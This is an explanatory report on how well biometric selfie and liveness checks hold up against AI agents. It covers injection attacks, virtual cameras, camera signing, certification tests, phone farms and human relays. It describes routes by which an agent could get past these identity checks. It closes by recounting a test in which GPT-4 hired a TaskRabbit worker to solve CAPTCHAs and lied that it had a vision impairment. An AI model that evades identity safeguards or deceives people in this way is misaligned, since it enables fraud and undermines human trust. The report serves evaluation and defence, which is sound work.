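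iProov's announcement doesn't say how many attacks it saw in either period, or how many checks it ran. A rise from 4 attacks to 50 would be about 1,150%, and so would a rise from 4,000 to 50,000. The data come from iProov's own monitoring, so the total could also rise because the company won more customers or became better at spotting attacks. The announcement is reasonable evidence that criminals have turned their attention to iPhones. It can't show how likely any particular selfie is to be false.

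Entrust's figures show how much the missing number of checks can matter. The number of injection attacks it recorded grew by 224%, but the rate grew by only 40%. If both figures cover the same checks, the number of checks must have grown about 2.3-fold (3.24 ÷ 1.40), which would account for more than half of the increase in recorded attacks.

Three other companies give actual numbers:

- Smile ID recorded more than 100,000 injection-style attempts a month in 2025, a year in which it drew on over 200 million identity checks, according to Tech Labari's *Smile ID Releases Report on Rapid Advancement of AI-Driven Fraud*. That is very roughly 0.6% of checks.
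- The security firm Group-IB counted 8,065 attempts to inject deepfake images into one lender's checks between January and August 2025, or about 33 a day, as Biometric Update's *Deepfake-as-a-Service revolutionizing biometrics spoofing and identity fraud* reports.
- Talsec, which protects mobile apps, helped with about 30 virtual-camera attacks in a year, compared with fewer than 10 in 2023, according to index.vn's *Biometric authentication no longer secure as cybercriminals can bypass bank security systems*.

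Talsec could truthfully advertise that its cases had more than tripled. None of these counts shows how many fakes got through unnoticed.

### The dispute over how easy injection is

Biometric Update's *Deepfakes are a threat to age assurance* (2026) reports that Robin Tombs, chief executive of the age-checking company Yoti, says it is now easier than ever for any digitally literate teenager to work out a simple injection attack on an age check. Persona's data give this some support, since 82% of the injections it caught used a basic virtual camera. Persona also says that free software and tutorials are easy to find. American Banker's *$300 AI tool kits let criminals bypass bank security* says a complete kit for defeating a bank's identity check costs under $300.

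Allgrove, by contrast, told the conference that emulators "mostly don't work" against systems that look for injection. In a test by the laboratory BixeLab, Oz Forensics' system blocked every injection attempt on the web, Android and iPhones, according to Biometric Update's *BixeLab test shows Oz Forensics’ biometric IAD protects against deepfake fraud*, which takes the result from the vendor's own post.

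Both accounts can be right because they describe different attackers and different services. Tombs is describing a simple attack of any kind, while Allgrove is describing one method used against systems built to stop it. Persona's 82% doesn't contradict Allgrove either, because it comes from failed attempts, and basic virtual cameras may dominate that sample partly because they are the easiest to catch.

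Many services aren't built to stop injection. The *2026 Injection Attack Detection Market Report & Buyer’s Guide*, by Biometric Update and Goode Intelligence, says that many organisations still think of fraud mainly as masks and photographs, and that vendors sometimes present defences against these as protection against injection. It also says that some buyers get injection detection as part of a liveness product without realising it. So a bank may not know whether it has this protection, and there seems to be no good count of how many banks have it.

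Suppose 60 of 100 services detect emulators perfectly and the other 40 don't look for them. A laboratory that tests only the 60 will find that emulators never work. A teenager who picks a service at random will get past this part of the check 40% of the time, and one who reads a forum first will do better. For someone who needs an account at one particular bank, the difficulty depends on which group that bank is in.

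Where defences exist, they seem to push attackers toward harder methods. Talsec's chief executive says that criminals once only had to crack a bank's app, but now have to interfere with the phone's operating system as well. Tombs and Allgrove also have a commercial interest, since Yoti's argument implies a need for injection detection and Allgrove's laboratory tests it.

### An agent without a camera

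A selfie request on a web page is the easiest case for an AI agent. An agent that can install programs on its computer could in principle respond through a virtual camera, without anyone having to prepare a phone. An agent confined to a rented browser can't install anything, so its operator would need to set up the machine first.

The agent would still need a suitable video. For a passive check, the agent's customer could record one herself and let the agent reuse it whenever a service asks for a selfie. Her face and name would be genuine, and the only false claim would be that she is in front of a camera now. Checking for forged faces would not catch this, although the service might notice that it had received the same video before.

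Random instructions are much harder for an agent because it has no performer to make the movements, while the team had one in the test on Google. Neither IOActive nor Khambholia reports a test in which an AI agent ran the attack by itself.

Getting past a phone app that checks its device takes work that an agent can't do through a browser. Someone has to obtain a phone, remove its restrictions and install the altered software. iProov (2025) described an iPhone tool that needs similar preparation. It sends deepfakes from a connected computer to a jailbroken phone, and the app treats them as live video. Once the phone is ready, whoever prepared it doesn't have to be there for each check. The Android toolkit accepts a stream from elsewhere, and its operator could use one phone against several services. A server that requires hardware proof of a locked bootloader should still reject that phone,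 unless the operator also has a working leaked key.

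## How services check that video came from a real camera

Device attestation doesn't verify the video, so a service that wants to detect injected video needs evidence about the camera. On a web page, the easiest evidence to get is how the camera behaves.

### Asking a camera to change its settings

A web page can request a larger picture or more frames per second from a camera. A physical camera usually takes a moment to adjust its hardware, whereas a virtual camera only changes some numbers in software. Virtual cameras also sometimes report a change they haven't made. *Virtual camera detection*, a December 2025 study by researchers at the verification company Verigram, tested whether these differences could expose injected video.

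During each session, the researchers' web page requested some ordinary picture sizes and frame rates and some sizes that hardly any camera offers. It recorded each request, what the browser reported, what the camera delivered and how long each change took. In one pair of sessions with the same browser and operating system, the real camera took more than 50 times as long as the virtual one for four of six changes. The real camera was almost as fast for the other two, so a single request would have been an unreliable test.

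The camera's name was less useful. In 2,078 of the 2,812 attack sessions, it didn't identify the virtual camera software, often because someone had replaced it with a custom name or a word such as "front" or "back". The researchers therefore left the name out of their models' input data.

Alongside the attacks, the dataset had 30,000 genuine sessions, all from browsers. Training used 60% of the sessions, validation 20% and the final test 20%. Two of the models used gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. The third model combined the first two. All three had an AUC above 0.9, and the choice of model made little difference.

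Some of this success may come from telling phones from laptops rather than from detecting virtual cameras. Windows computers accounted for 42% of the attacks but only 7% of the genuine sessions, because most genuine customers used Android phones. By the study's counts, ranking sessions only by how common attacks were on each operating system would give an AUC of about 0.75. The operating system isn't among the listed inputs, but phone and laptop cameras probably respond differently to the same requests, so the models could have learned to tell them apart.

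An AUC also doesn't show the error rates at the threshold a bank has to pick. The study reports these rates at three thresholds, and the last two columns below apply them to the hypothetical bank with 100,000 sessions, of which 1,000 are attacks.

| APCER | BPCER | Attacks flagged | Genuine sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.6% | 900 | 14,454 |
| 1% | 68.3% | 990 | 67,617 |
| 0.1% | 91.7% | 999 | 90,783 |

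If the bank rejected everyone flagged at the first setting, it would turn away about one genuine customer in seven, and only one flagged session in 17 would be an attack. That is hard to reconcile with the researchers' description of the setting as balanced, with good usability. The setting makes more sense as a trigger for a second test. The bank could ask flagged visitors to make random gestures or continue in its phone app, which would delay most of them by a minute instead of denying them an account. The researchers suggest something similar, with later checks catching the attacks that this one misses.

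Moving to the second setting would catch 90 more attacks but flag another 53,163 genuine sessions, which almost no bank would accept. The figures for the stricter settings are also rough because the final test contained about 562 attacks. An APCER of 1% therefore means five or six missed attacks, and 0.1% means less than one. The researchers say that training on a larger dataset noticeably improved the results, so a company with millions of sessions may do better.

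As with the timing of graphics hardware, the visitor's own browser supplies all the measurements. The researchers accept that an attacker could falsify them, but think the expertise and effort needed would probably outweigh the benefit. That depends on what the account is worth, and one skilled person could do the work and sell the resulting program to people who couldn't. The study covers only virtual camera software, so it provides no evidence about hardware that imitates a camera or altered code that replaces the picture later.

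### Checking whether a hand is holding the phone

A phone app can also use movement as evidence. A phone in someone's hand tilts and trembles, while an emulator in a data centre has no real movement to measure. Nearly every phone contains an accelerometer, which measures acceleration and the pull of gravity, and so shows how the phone is tilted. An app can record its readings during a selfie without asking the customer to do anything.

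Rantahalvari, Silvén and colleagues (2026), in *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks*, tested this with a modified version of a commercial identity-checking app. Thirty seated people took a total of 375 selfies on the same model of phone, in one session each. In the recordings, people typically brought the phone closer to vertical before the picture, held it fairly still for about a second afterwards, probably while the app showed that the selfie had worked, and then tilted it back.

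The first task was to separate genuine selfies from attacks. The researchers tried anomaly detectors, which flag recordings that differ too much from their training data. They trained the detectors only on genuine selfies, set the threshold to reject about 1% of those selfies, and then tested three stand-ins for attacks. The table gives the results for the two most successful detectors, using the accelerometer alone.

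| Test recordings | Number | QUANT with nearest neighbours | ROCKAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone on a table or stand, filming a face on another screen | 6 | 0% accepted | 0% accepted |
| Phone in the hand, filming a face on another screen | 11 | 18.2% accepted | 63.6% accepted |
| Genuine movement, with the time of the selfie shifted by 1.5 to 3 seconds | 18 | 77.8% accepted | 67.8% accepted |
| Average of the three attack types | | 32.0% accepted | 43.8% accepted |
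| Genuine selfies | | 2.37% rejected | 0% rejected |

These acceptance and rejection rates correspond roughly to APCER and BPCER. The averages weight each stand-in equally, though real attackers would have no reason to use them equally often. The samples are also small. The 18.2% in the second row is two recordings out of eleven, and a detector that missed a third of stationary phones would still catch six in a row about 9% of the time. The first row is still probably the most reliable, because a phone lying on a table produces very different readings from one in a hand.

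The third row is a better guide to injection, because someone who injects video into a phone may be holding it normally. Most of the recordings in that row passed. Rantahalvari and colleagues warn that none of the stand-ins is a full injection test, and they didn't run any software that replaces the camera's picture. They present movement as a supporting signal, which can add to the case for rejecting someone but can't overrule a failed face comparison.

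The other two tasks tested whether movement could identify the customer. The best of seven classifiers had an equal error rate of 1.07%, which is the error rate at the threshold where it wrongly accepted people as often as it wrongly rejected them. With a threshold set in advance, it rejected 1.40% of genuine attempts and accepted 7.01% of impostors. But it had trained on recordings from all 30 people, including those who later played the impostors. Every reported detector that trained only on ten recordings of one customer accepted more than half of the impostors.

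All of each person's recordings also came from one sitting, which can make such a test look more accurate than it is. For example, the phone's compass recorded the direction each person was facing, and a program could have used that to recognise them. Rantahalvari and colleagues corrected for this, but other patterns specific to a single sitting may remain. A bank opening an account also has no earlier recordings of the customer, so even a perfect version of this test would be useful only at later logins.

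An attacker who controls the phone can inject false video while holding the phone as a customer would, so the accelerometer readings are real. Rantahalvari and colleagues exclude this case from their study and say that movement data alone can't detect it. An attacker using an emulator has to invent the readings or reuse some from a genuine selfie. The researchers cite earlier work in which false sensor data reached Android apps even on unrooted phones, though Android has since restricted some of those methods.

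A stricter check could compare the phone's movement with the video. When a hand tilts the phone, the background should shift in the picture at the same moment, but the background in an old recording wouldn't match the movement. The study couldn't test this because its dataset contains no video. The check should make it harder to inject a prepared video, though someone who controls both the movement data and the video could in principle adjust one to fit the other. A live face swap might pass without that adjustment, because if the software changed only the face in the phone's own camera picture, the background would still move correctly.

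### Putting the key inside the camera

The readings in both checks are unsigned, so the server can't tell whether someone has changed them. Some camera makers now sign the picture instead. Most follow C2PA, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity for attaching a signed record of a picture's origin and edits. The standard is mainly meant to help news organisations and their readers, but a bank also needs to know where a selfie came from and whether it has been edited.

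Whether a signature shows that video came from a real camera depends on when the camera signs. Apple (2026) argues that earlier systems signed too late, after the camera's software had finished processing the picture. An attacker could insert false data between the sensor and the software, or take over the operating system and change the picture before it was signed. The signature would still be valid, and would protect the forgery against any later change. In *Signing Right Away*, Jang (2025) proposes protecting the whole path from sensor to finished file inside trusted hardware. The design has to stop an attacker from altering the data, connecting a false sensor or resending old data.

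In Apple's system, called Reference Image, the camera sensor creates a pair of keys in the factory. The private key never leaves the sensor, and Apple certifies the public key. When the owner chooses a special camera mode, the sensor restarts in a state where its own software can't alter the pixels, then signs them before the operating system receives them.

The phone's Secure Enclave then adds a second signature, because some facts about the picture, such as the zoom, don't come from the sensor. Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, set out what each signature covers. In simplified form:

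sensor signature = Sign(sensor's key; pixels + fingerprint of the time and device records)

Enclave signature = Sign(Enclave's key; fingerprint of the sensor signature + camera settings)

A fingerprint here is a short value that changes if anything in the original data changes. The first signature fails if someone replaces the pixels, and the second fails if they attach the camera settings from one photograph to another. A factory record also pairs each sensor with its Enclave so that nobody can remove a genuine sensor and use it in other equipment, as Engadget's *Here's how the iPhone 18 Pro's Apple Reference Image tech works* explains.

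The time of capture needs separate proof because a phone's owner can change its clock. Canon's C2PA cameras record the time from their internal clocks, and Canon warns that this may not match the actual time of capture. Apple's phones instead collect signed timestamps from Apple's servers, every 15 minutes on average. The last timestamp collected before a photograph and one collected afterwards show that the owner took the photograph between those two times.

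For an identity check, these timestamps would be better evidence than a phone's clock but weaker than a nonce. If two banks asked for a selfie within the same half hour, someone could send both the same photograph, and both would accept its timestamps. If the camera signed each bank's nonce along with the pixels, neither bank would accept a picture signed for the other.

The signed raw sensor data needs colour reconstruction, correction and compression to become a viewable picture, and a compromised phone could alter the picture during these steps. Apple therefore does them on its own servers, which check the signatures, produce the image and sign it with Apple's key. Apple says that outside experts can examine the software and that the company can't see the pictures.

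Husain and Nguyen object that checking which program is running doesn't prove what it does with a photograph. In a small model of the system, they ran two programs that passed the same checks and returned identical images for 27 photographs. One also secretly kept data from which they could reconstruct a small version of each picture almost perfectly. They don't claim that Apple does this, but a customer who sent a selfie through such a system would be relying on Apple's approval of the software as well as the mathematics of the signature.

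Apple launched its photo verification feature in September 2026 for professional and everyday photography. A bank couldn't use it for selfie checks without changes, because it covers photographs from the main rear camera on the iPhone 18 Pro models, and selfie checks use the front camera. According to its launch announcement (2026), Apple offers other apps a way to view reference images. At launch, owners couldn't take these images in the EU, and the feature was unavailable in China, according to Help Net Security's *Apple is building photo verification for the people who need it most* (2026).

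### A valid signature on a filmed screen

If someone plays a deepfake on a good monitor and photographs it with a signing camera, the signature should be valid, because it covers what the sensor measured, not what was in front of the lens. The pixels are unaltered, and the time and device records are true. A stronger key or a more secure chip wouldn't change this. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers raised the same objection when Apple published its design, and that some questioned whether identity verification was the right use for it.

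Apple runs a second check, in which an AI model tests whether the raw data has the physical characteristics of its sensors. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, notes that Apple doesn't specify in its technical account whether this check looks for photographs of screens. A model that looked only for signs of a genuine sensor would have no basis for rejecting one, since a genuine sensor took the picture.

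Sony tries to detect when a camera is photographing a screen. Its cameras record extra information at capture, which its service uses to verify that the subject was three-dimensional. This should work well against a flat monitor, but it may not catch a mask, which also has depth. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* covers still images only, and Sony says it doesn't check whether a photograph shows what someone claims it shows. Sony opened the service to individual photographers on 2 December 2026, according to Digital Camera World's *Sony launches new image authenticity proof service*.

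Software can also look for signs in the picture that the camera was filming a screen. Research summarised in *Mitigating S-RAHA* (2026) found that photographs of screens tend to have inconsistent texture, uneven lighting and distorted shapes. Like a passive liveness check, this method relies on how the picture looks, so it carries the same risk that better screens and cameras will remove the clues.

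The signature still helps, because if a service accepts only signed pictures, the forger has to film the fake, which brings back the glare and lost detail. Random flashes of light would also become more useful, since a fake on a monitor would have to respond to them through a real camera. Without a signature, the forger can inject a file, and detectors then have to look for inconsistencies in the content, according to *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of attacks on identity documents.

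The accelerometer could also help here. An operator could fix a signing phone in front of a monitor and let an AI agent choose what to display, with no person nearby. The pictures would have valid signatures, but the phone would be as still as the six phones on the table in the Finnish experiment, all of which were rejected by both detectors listed above. The operator would have to move an unmodified phone to change its readings.

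### Nikon's withdrawn certificates

A camera can also sign a picture that its sensor never captured. On 27 August 2025, Nikon (2025) released software for its Z6 III camera that added C2PA signatures through a new authenticity service. Eight days later, the company confirmed a fault that the photographer Adam Horshack had found. The camera's multiple-exposure mode, which combines several pictures into one, could produce a signed image from an unsigned photograph taken with another camera.

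Horshack later used the same weakness to get the camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). The signed image was an exact digital copy of the generated one, not a photograph of a screen. He didn't have to steal a key, because the camera used its own key to sign data that had come from elsewhere. This is a risk whenever signing happens after the data leaves the sensor.

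Nikon suspended the service and revoked every certificate it had issued. It told customers that the credentials on their existing pictures were no longer valid, so honest photographers lost their proof along with Horshack. The suspension alone hadn't stopped cameras from signing pictures, because a camera that already held a certificate could keep using it as long as its owner didn't connect it to Nikon's online service.

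The revocation had limited effect at first because the available tools for checking C2PA pictures didn't look up revoked certificates by default. The pug picture still passed until Horshack turned the lookup on. A bank that skipped the lookup could likewise accept selfies signed with a revoked certificate, just as a server that ignores Google's revocation list will keep accepting leaked attestation keys.

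Apple has tried to make revocation less drastic with a system that can revoke one photograph or every photograph from one sensor, according to a company description quoted in Tsai's *Apple Reference Image* (2026). That would work well against a single misused phone. If the fault were in the sensor's design, as Nikon's was in its camera's software, Apple might still have to revoke pictures from every phone with that type of sensor.

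### Imitable readings and secret keys

A camera's delays and a phone's movements reach the server as ordinary numbers, often through software that the attacker controls. They contain no secret, so anyone who learns which numbers look normal can supply them. This takes some work, which may discourage a teenager or a fraudster who wants one modest account. But attackers don't have to repeat the work for each victim, and if the service retrains its model, they only have to redo part of it.

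An attacker can't learn to forge a camera's signature by studying valid ones, however many they collect. Without the key, they have to find a fault like Nikon's or put the fake in front of the lens. The bank has to trust the company that put the key in the camera. It can measure how often genuine customers fail a motion check, but it can't inspect the inside of a sensor, and it may learn of a fault only when the maker revokes the certificates.

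## What independent tests and certificates show

A bank that buys a face check can rarely test it properly. It would need masks, altered phones, several hundred volunteers and staff who know how to attack such systems, so it relies on a laboratory that has them. The result covers only one version of the product, on certain devices, and the attacks the laboratory tried.

### One standard for masks, another for injection

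ISO/IEC 30107-3 sets out how to test for presentation attacks. Testers hold printed photographs, screens and masks up to a real camera and count how many the product accepts. Organisations that use the standard, such as NIST and the FIDO Alliance, set the pass mark. A proper test report also describes the types of attack, the testers' skill and the product's intended use, according to a summary of the 2017 edition in *Presentation Attack Detection for Iris Recognition* (2018). An advertisement that gives only the standard's number omits most of the information a buyer needs.

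The European standards body CEN published a separate specification for injection attacks, CEN/TS 18099, *Biometric data injection attack detection*, in November 2024. It covers attacks that replace or change the picture before software extracts the facial features. Allgrove, whose laboratory runs such tests, wants products to defend against both the method of an attack (such as an emulator) and its instrument (such as a deepfake video), according to Biometric Update's *Fraud evolved Ingenium spotlights biometric injection attacks and IAD assurance*. A product that detects only deepfakes would still accept a stolen recording of a real person, so buyers should ask which combinations of method and instrument the laboratory tried.

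Passing one of these tests is no evidence of passing the other. A product might pass the first by detecting glare from a screen and the second by detecting emulators.

A certificate that mentions deepfakes may refer to either a presentation attack test or an injection test. FIDO added deepfake videos to its presentation attacks in 2023, according to the revision history in the FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025). In that test, the video has to reach the product through its camera, as a photograph would. The injection test is the relevant one for an AI agent that has only software.

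No international standard for injection attacks is finished yet. The planned one, ISO/IEC 25456, will use the European specification as its starting point, according to Biometric Update's *iProov certified for biometric deepfake protection with Ingenium IAD test*. In early 2026, Allgrove expected the standard to take almost two more years.

### What NIST, ETSI and FIDO require

The NIST guidelines (Temoshok et al.) require identity providers to have independent organisations periodically test their face matching and presentation attack detection, and to publish at least a summary of the results. The tests must follow ISO/IEC 30107-3, and the system must accept fewer than 7% of impostor attacks.

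That 7% includes only fakes that get past the whole system, including the comparison with the licence photograph, so it is not an APCER, which covers the liveness check alone. A lifelike mask that resembles nobody in particular would raise a product's APCER but not its whole-system figure. Someone comparing two products has to check that both reports use the same measure.

The guidelines require defences against injection but name no standard for testing them. Providers must test their forgery-detection software against whatever fakes are available, record how many it misses and show the figures to client services on request. Those rules do not require an outside laboratory to run the tests, but the separate rule on independent testing mentions "attack detection algorithms", which a strict reader might take to include injection.

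Europe has gone further. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards institute, writes the identity-checking rules for "trust services", such as companies that issue electronic signatures. The current version, TS 119 461 v2.1.1, requires independent injection testing under CEN/TS 18099, as Rantahalvari and colleagues report. CEN/TS 18099 lets products reject up to 15% of genuine users, according to iProov (2026), which says its own product rejected 1.3%.

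FIDO certifies software that compares a selfie with an identity document, based on tests by laboratories it has accredited. In 2021 it capped the share of presentation attacks that a product could accept at 15% for a lower level and 7% for a higher one, though it has since reorganised the levels. A separate certificate covers the document's authenticity, so a product could earn FIDO's selfie-matching certificate while accepting forged licences.

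FIDO's requirements for injection are less clear. FIDO Alliance's *Face Verification* lists injection among the threats that its certification tests for, but Haider writes that the published requirements address injection without requiring a laboratory to try an injection attack on the product. Both accounts can be true if the certifiers review a vendor's description of its defences, and Haider advises buyers to ask whether that is what happened.

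FIDO changed its rules in 2026. According to Biometric Update, Schuckers told FIDO's conference that version 5.0 brings the programme closer to the NIST guidelines, with more volunteers in the higher-level tests and stricter limits on wrong matches and wrong rejections. None of the reported changes requires a laboratory injection test. In August, FIDO Alliance's *Face Verification Resource Documentation* still listed version 4.1 as active, so many current certificates are probably based on the older requirements.

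A European trust service therefore needs a laboratory injection test, while an American bank that follows NIST probably does not. Such tests seem to have been rare until recently. After an evaluation in September 2025, iProov announced that it was the only vendor with independent confirmation of meeting NIST's new requirements.

### The Homeland Security tests

The most informative public results come from the US Department of Homeland Security, which tests commercial products at a facility in Maryland. Its reports, unlike certificates, include the products that did badly.

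In 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security tested 21 liveness systems with 660 volunteers and more than 1,200 presentation attacks, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*. The department had chosen systems it thought represented the state of the art. Two active and two passive systems stopped every attack. The median system missed 2% of the printouts and screens, which were the cheapest attacks in the test, and the worst missed 88%.

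Active checks rejected genuine users more often than passive checks did. The best active system accepted 94% of them and the worst 41%. Active systems wrongly rejected 9% of people aged 18 to 45, but 20% of those aged 46 and over. The median passive system made no errors with genuine users, though the worst accepted only 62%.

The next round, in 2025, was called the Remote Identity Validation Rally. It tested 18 liveness systems, using 645 volunteers and three phone models, according to Paravision (2026), one of the vendors. Class A attacks used printouts and screens, class B used masks or cut-out photographs, and class C used specialised hardware or other expensive methods.

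Only two of the 18 systems met all the department's minimum standards. Paravision's passive system had an APCER of 1.7% and a BPCER of about 0.5%. The next-best passive system missed about eight times as many attacks, which would be nearly 14%. Idemia's active system also met the standards, with an APCER of 3.3% and a BPCER of 4.8%, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. Eight of the 12 passive systems performed well enough with genuine users to pass, but only Paravision's stopped enough attacks. A vendor could therefore have made a weak product look good by reporting only its BPCER.

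In the DHS RIVR test in Maryland, Identy.io's product accepted no attacks but narrowly failed because it rejected too many genuine iPhone users, about 6% compared with 3.4% on Android. It had previously accepted no attacks and rejected no genuine users in an ISO/IEC 30107-3 test by the laboratory iBeta, according to the company's announcement, *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026). The product may have changed between the two tests, but differences in the people and phones tested could alone explain the gap.

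Liveness is one of three components in these tests. The department later published typical results for each in 2025, as Biometric Update's *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing* reports:

| Component | Genuine users accepted (median) | Fraud detected |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing the selfie with the document | 99% | 99.99% of impostors |
| Liveness | 96% | 53% of the most successful attack (median) |
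| Validating the document | 79% | 87% of fake documents (median) |

About one in four genuine users failed to get through the whole process. Multiplying the three acceptance rates gives almost the same result (0.99 × 0.96 × 0.79 = 0.75), and most of the failures come from the document check. A service can't simply refuse a quarter of its customers, so it needs another way in, such as a video call with staff, which an attacker can also request.

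The 99.99% figure for face comparison is less reassuring than it looks. In the 2024 round, impostors from the same demographic group as their victim succeeded ten times as often as random impostors, and a criminal with many stolen licences can choose one whose holder is from his own group.

One of the seven document-checking systems tested in 2025 rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and still accepted more than 10% of the fakes, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. *Inside DHS's RIVR* (Singal, 2026) explains that the fakes were physical cards, not AI-generated images. The results therefore don't show how the same software would treat a generated picture of a licence, which is what an agent that can't print a card would send.

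### Dim rooms and unsupervised selfies

Even the rate at which systems reject genuine users depends heavily on how the laboratory takes the pictures. *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026), which has a Homeland Security co-author, tested nine commercial passive systems on pictures of 634 volunteers. Before the test, each vendor had set its system to reject about 1% of genuine users. The researchers considered a system acceptable if it rejected fewer than 3% on each of three phones.

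Seven of the nine systems met this standard in office lighting, with a staff member guiding the volunteer and checking the picture. When volunteers followed on-screen instructions on their own, which is how most customers take a selfie, only four did. In a dim room, the number fell to one. The researchers' statistical model predicts that a typical system with a 1.4% rejection rate in the office would reject 2.8% of unsupervised users and 5.4% of people in low light.

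Individual systems varied far more. One rejected nobody in office light, but in the dark it rejected 66% of people using an iPhone and 4% of those using a Samsung. A bank whose customers open accounts in the evening could buy this product because of its excellent score in office light, then find that it rejects many of them. The bank would probably loosen the settings, which would let more attacks through. Howard and colleagues measured only the errors for genuine users, so their study doesn't show how many more attacks would succeed.

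### The 2026 expansion to deepfakes

In September 2026 the department announced a second rally that adds deepfakes and AI-generated documents. Kimery (2026), in *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs*, noted that the department had not published a protocol and that it was unclear whether injection would have its own test. A technical webinar on 30 September gave some of the details.

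The new deepfake track will test whether detectors work on fakes from many generators. Each company that enters a detector will contribute 1,000 deepfake images that its own product catches but that might fool others. This provides difficult material from people who know where the weaknesses are, but the vendors' images will all be ones that at least one product can already detect. Fakes that no product can detect would have to come from elsewhere, and the department is also asking other organisations for material.

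Companies in the document track can choose to have their software tested on generated or altered images of documents. Both options test the content of the image. The published design doesn't have testers feed video through a virtual camera or an altered phone, so the results will probably be of little use in judging whether a product can detect video delivered in these ways.

In the document track, the department counts a fake as detected if the software fails with an error on it, so software that crashed on every document would score 100% for detecting fakes. Buyers therefore also need to look at the software's rejection rate for genuine documents and at its system error rate, which the department measures separately.

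No results have been published yet. Companies had until 20 November to deliver their document and face-matching systems, and applications for the liveness and deepfake tracks were due to open in December, with testing to continue into 2027. The results will be anonymous unless a company chooses to identify itself. The department plans to name companies by default from the third rally.

### Why laboratory scores may not hold up

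A laboratory tries a preselected set of attacks a fixed number of times each, but a criminal switches to whatever works against a particular product and repeats it. The 53% in the table is therefore a better guide to real attacks than an average over all the attacks tested. Someone who already knew the most successful attack would get past the median system 47% of the time.

A product that gets a perfect score in testing may still be vulnerable to repeated attempts. If a laboratory tries a mask 150 times and the product rejects it every time, the mask's true success rate could still, statistically, be as high as 2%. At that rate, a program could keep trying long after most people would give up.

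Products also change after the test. Vendors update their software, banks adjust the thresholds, and customers buy new phones. The 2025 rally and the study by Howard and colleagues both used an iPhone 14, a Galaxy S22 and a Pixel 7, all models from 2022. NIST requires periodic independent tests but doesn't say how often. It recommends, but doesn't require, that providers run their own tests when a vendor updates an algorithm. The certificate is no evidence of how a newer version performs, though that version might well be better than the certified one. Haider suggests asking for the test date and the platforms covered, and a buyer could also ask for the version number.

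A fixed set of attacks also becomes outdated quickly. Howard and colleagues point out that developers can train their software on public collections of fakes, and then score better on those collections than on new fakes. Secret test sets prevent this, but their fakes still come from the tools available when the set was assembled. Covering the face, for example, defeated the face-swap tools of 2022 but did much less against a newer one. NIST's *GenAI* project reports that deepfake detectors lose 45 to 50% of their performance between academic tests and real use, though its summary omits which measure of performance fell.

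The department's answer is to test about twice a year and keep changing the presentation attacks. This should keep the scores relevant, but it makes rounds harder to compare. If a product stops 90% of attacks in one round and 80% in the next, the cause may be a worse product or better attacks. The department could tell which by repeating some old attacks in each new round.

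## Real phones, hired people and the cost of each pass

Laboratory tests measure how well a product detects fakes, but an agent doesn't need a fake if its operator owns a genuine phone or can find a person willing to help. Everything the service receives is then authentic, so a better detector wouldn't help. The protection depends on how much the phone or the helper costs and how many times the operator can use them.

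### Racks of working phones

A phone farm is a collection of real phones that one operator controls from a computer. In *FunFoneFarm and the Off-the-Shelf Scam Economy* (July 2026), Elizen, Santos and Sell describe one that they bought and took apart for HUMAN, a company that sells bot detection. It had 20 phones, stripped to their circuit boards, in a rack that supplied power and connections. Sellers list such racks on ordinary shopping sites. Elizen and colleagues put the price at about $1,000, or $50 a phone.

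AI helped the farm's operator write and test scripts for tapping and swiping, but it didn't run the phones. An agent could probably run them too, since the farm's software already reads the screen and presses the buttons.

The researchers don't report whether the boards could pass device attestation. A salvaged board keeps its secure hardware, so it might pass if its bootloader is locked and it runs the manufacturer's system. But farm phones are often several generations old and probably no longer get security updates. Without those updates, they would lose Play Integrity's strong label on Android 13 and later, but not on older versions. A bank that wants to keep out cheap phones therefore also has to refuse older versions of Android, which shuts out the honest customers who still use them.

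An operator can also rent 25 virtual phones in a data centre for $1,200 a month. These should fail a hardware check for the same reason as any other emulator. Each costs $48 a month, nearly the purchase price of a circuit board, so if fraudsters pay that, many of the services they target presumably don't check for hardware evidence.

Criminals aren't the only people who run phone farms. Doublespeed, a startup backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, used one to run at least hundreds of AI-generated social media accounts that promoted products. In late 2025 a hacker took control of the more than 1,000 smartphones in its farm, according to 404 Media's *Hack Reveals the a16z-Backed Phone Farm Flooding TikTok With AI Influencers*. The company was still using a phone farm when a hacker got in again, according to 404 Media's *Hacker Compromises a16z-Backed Phone Farm*.

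The same arrangement works with computers. Oleksandr Didenko paid people in Virginia, Tennessee and California to keep computers in their homes for overseas clients, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme That Generated Income*. He managed as many as 871 identities, and North Korean workers used stolen ones to get jobs at 40 American companies. In February 2026 a court sentenced him to 60 months in prison. The remote workers were people, but an AI agent using the same computers would also have passed if an employer checked only for a real computer at an American address.

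### Passing the challenge to someone else

A relay needs less equipment than a farm. One compromised phone can sign attestations for an emulator elsewhere, and one person can solve a puzzle that an agent forwards. Some companies now include human help in their ordinary services. Wajo, a personal AI assistant company, uses human workers for phone calls and CAPTCHAs, according to *Зад вашия AI агент все пак може да стои човек*, Vesti.bg's Bulgarian summary of a CNBC report.

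ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example* describes the best-known case, an older test of an early version of GPT-4, which could not process images. The researchers gave the model a debit card with $250 and an account on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. They told it to hire someone to open an account at a CAPTCHA-solving service. The worker did so, then solved two more puzzles from screenshots. When the worker asked whether the model, which was using the name "Mary", was a robot, it claimed it needed help because of a vision impairment.

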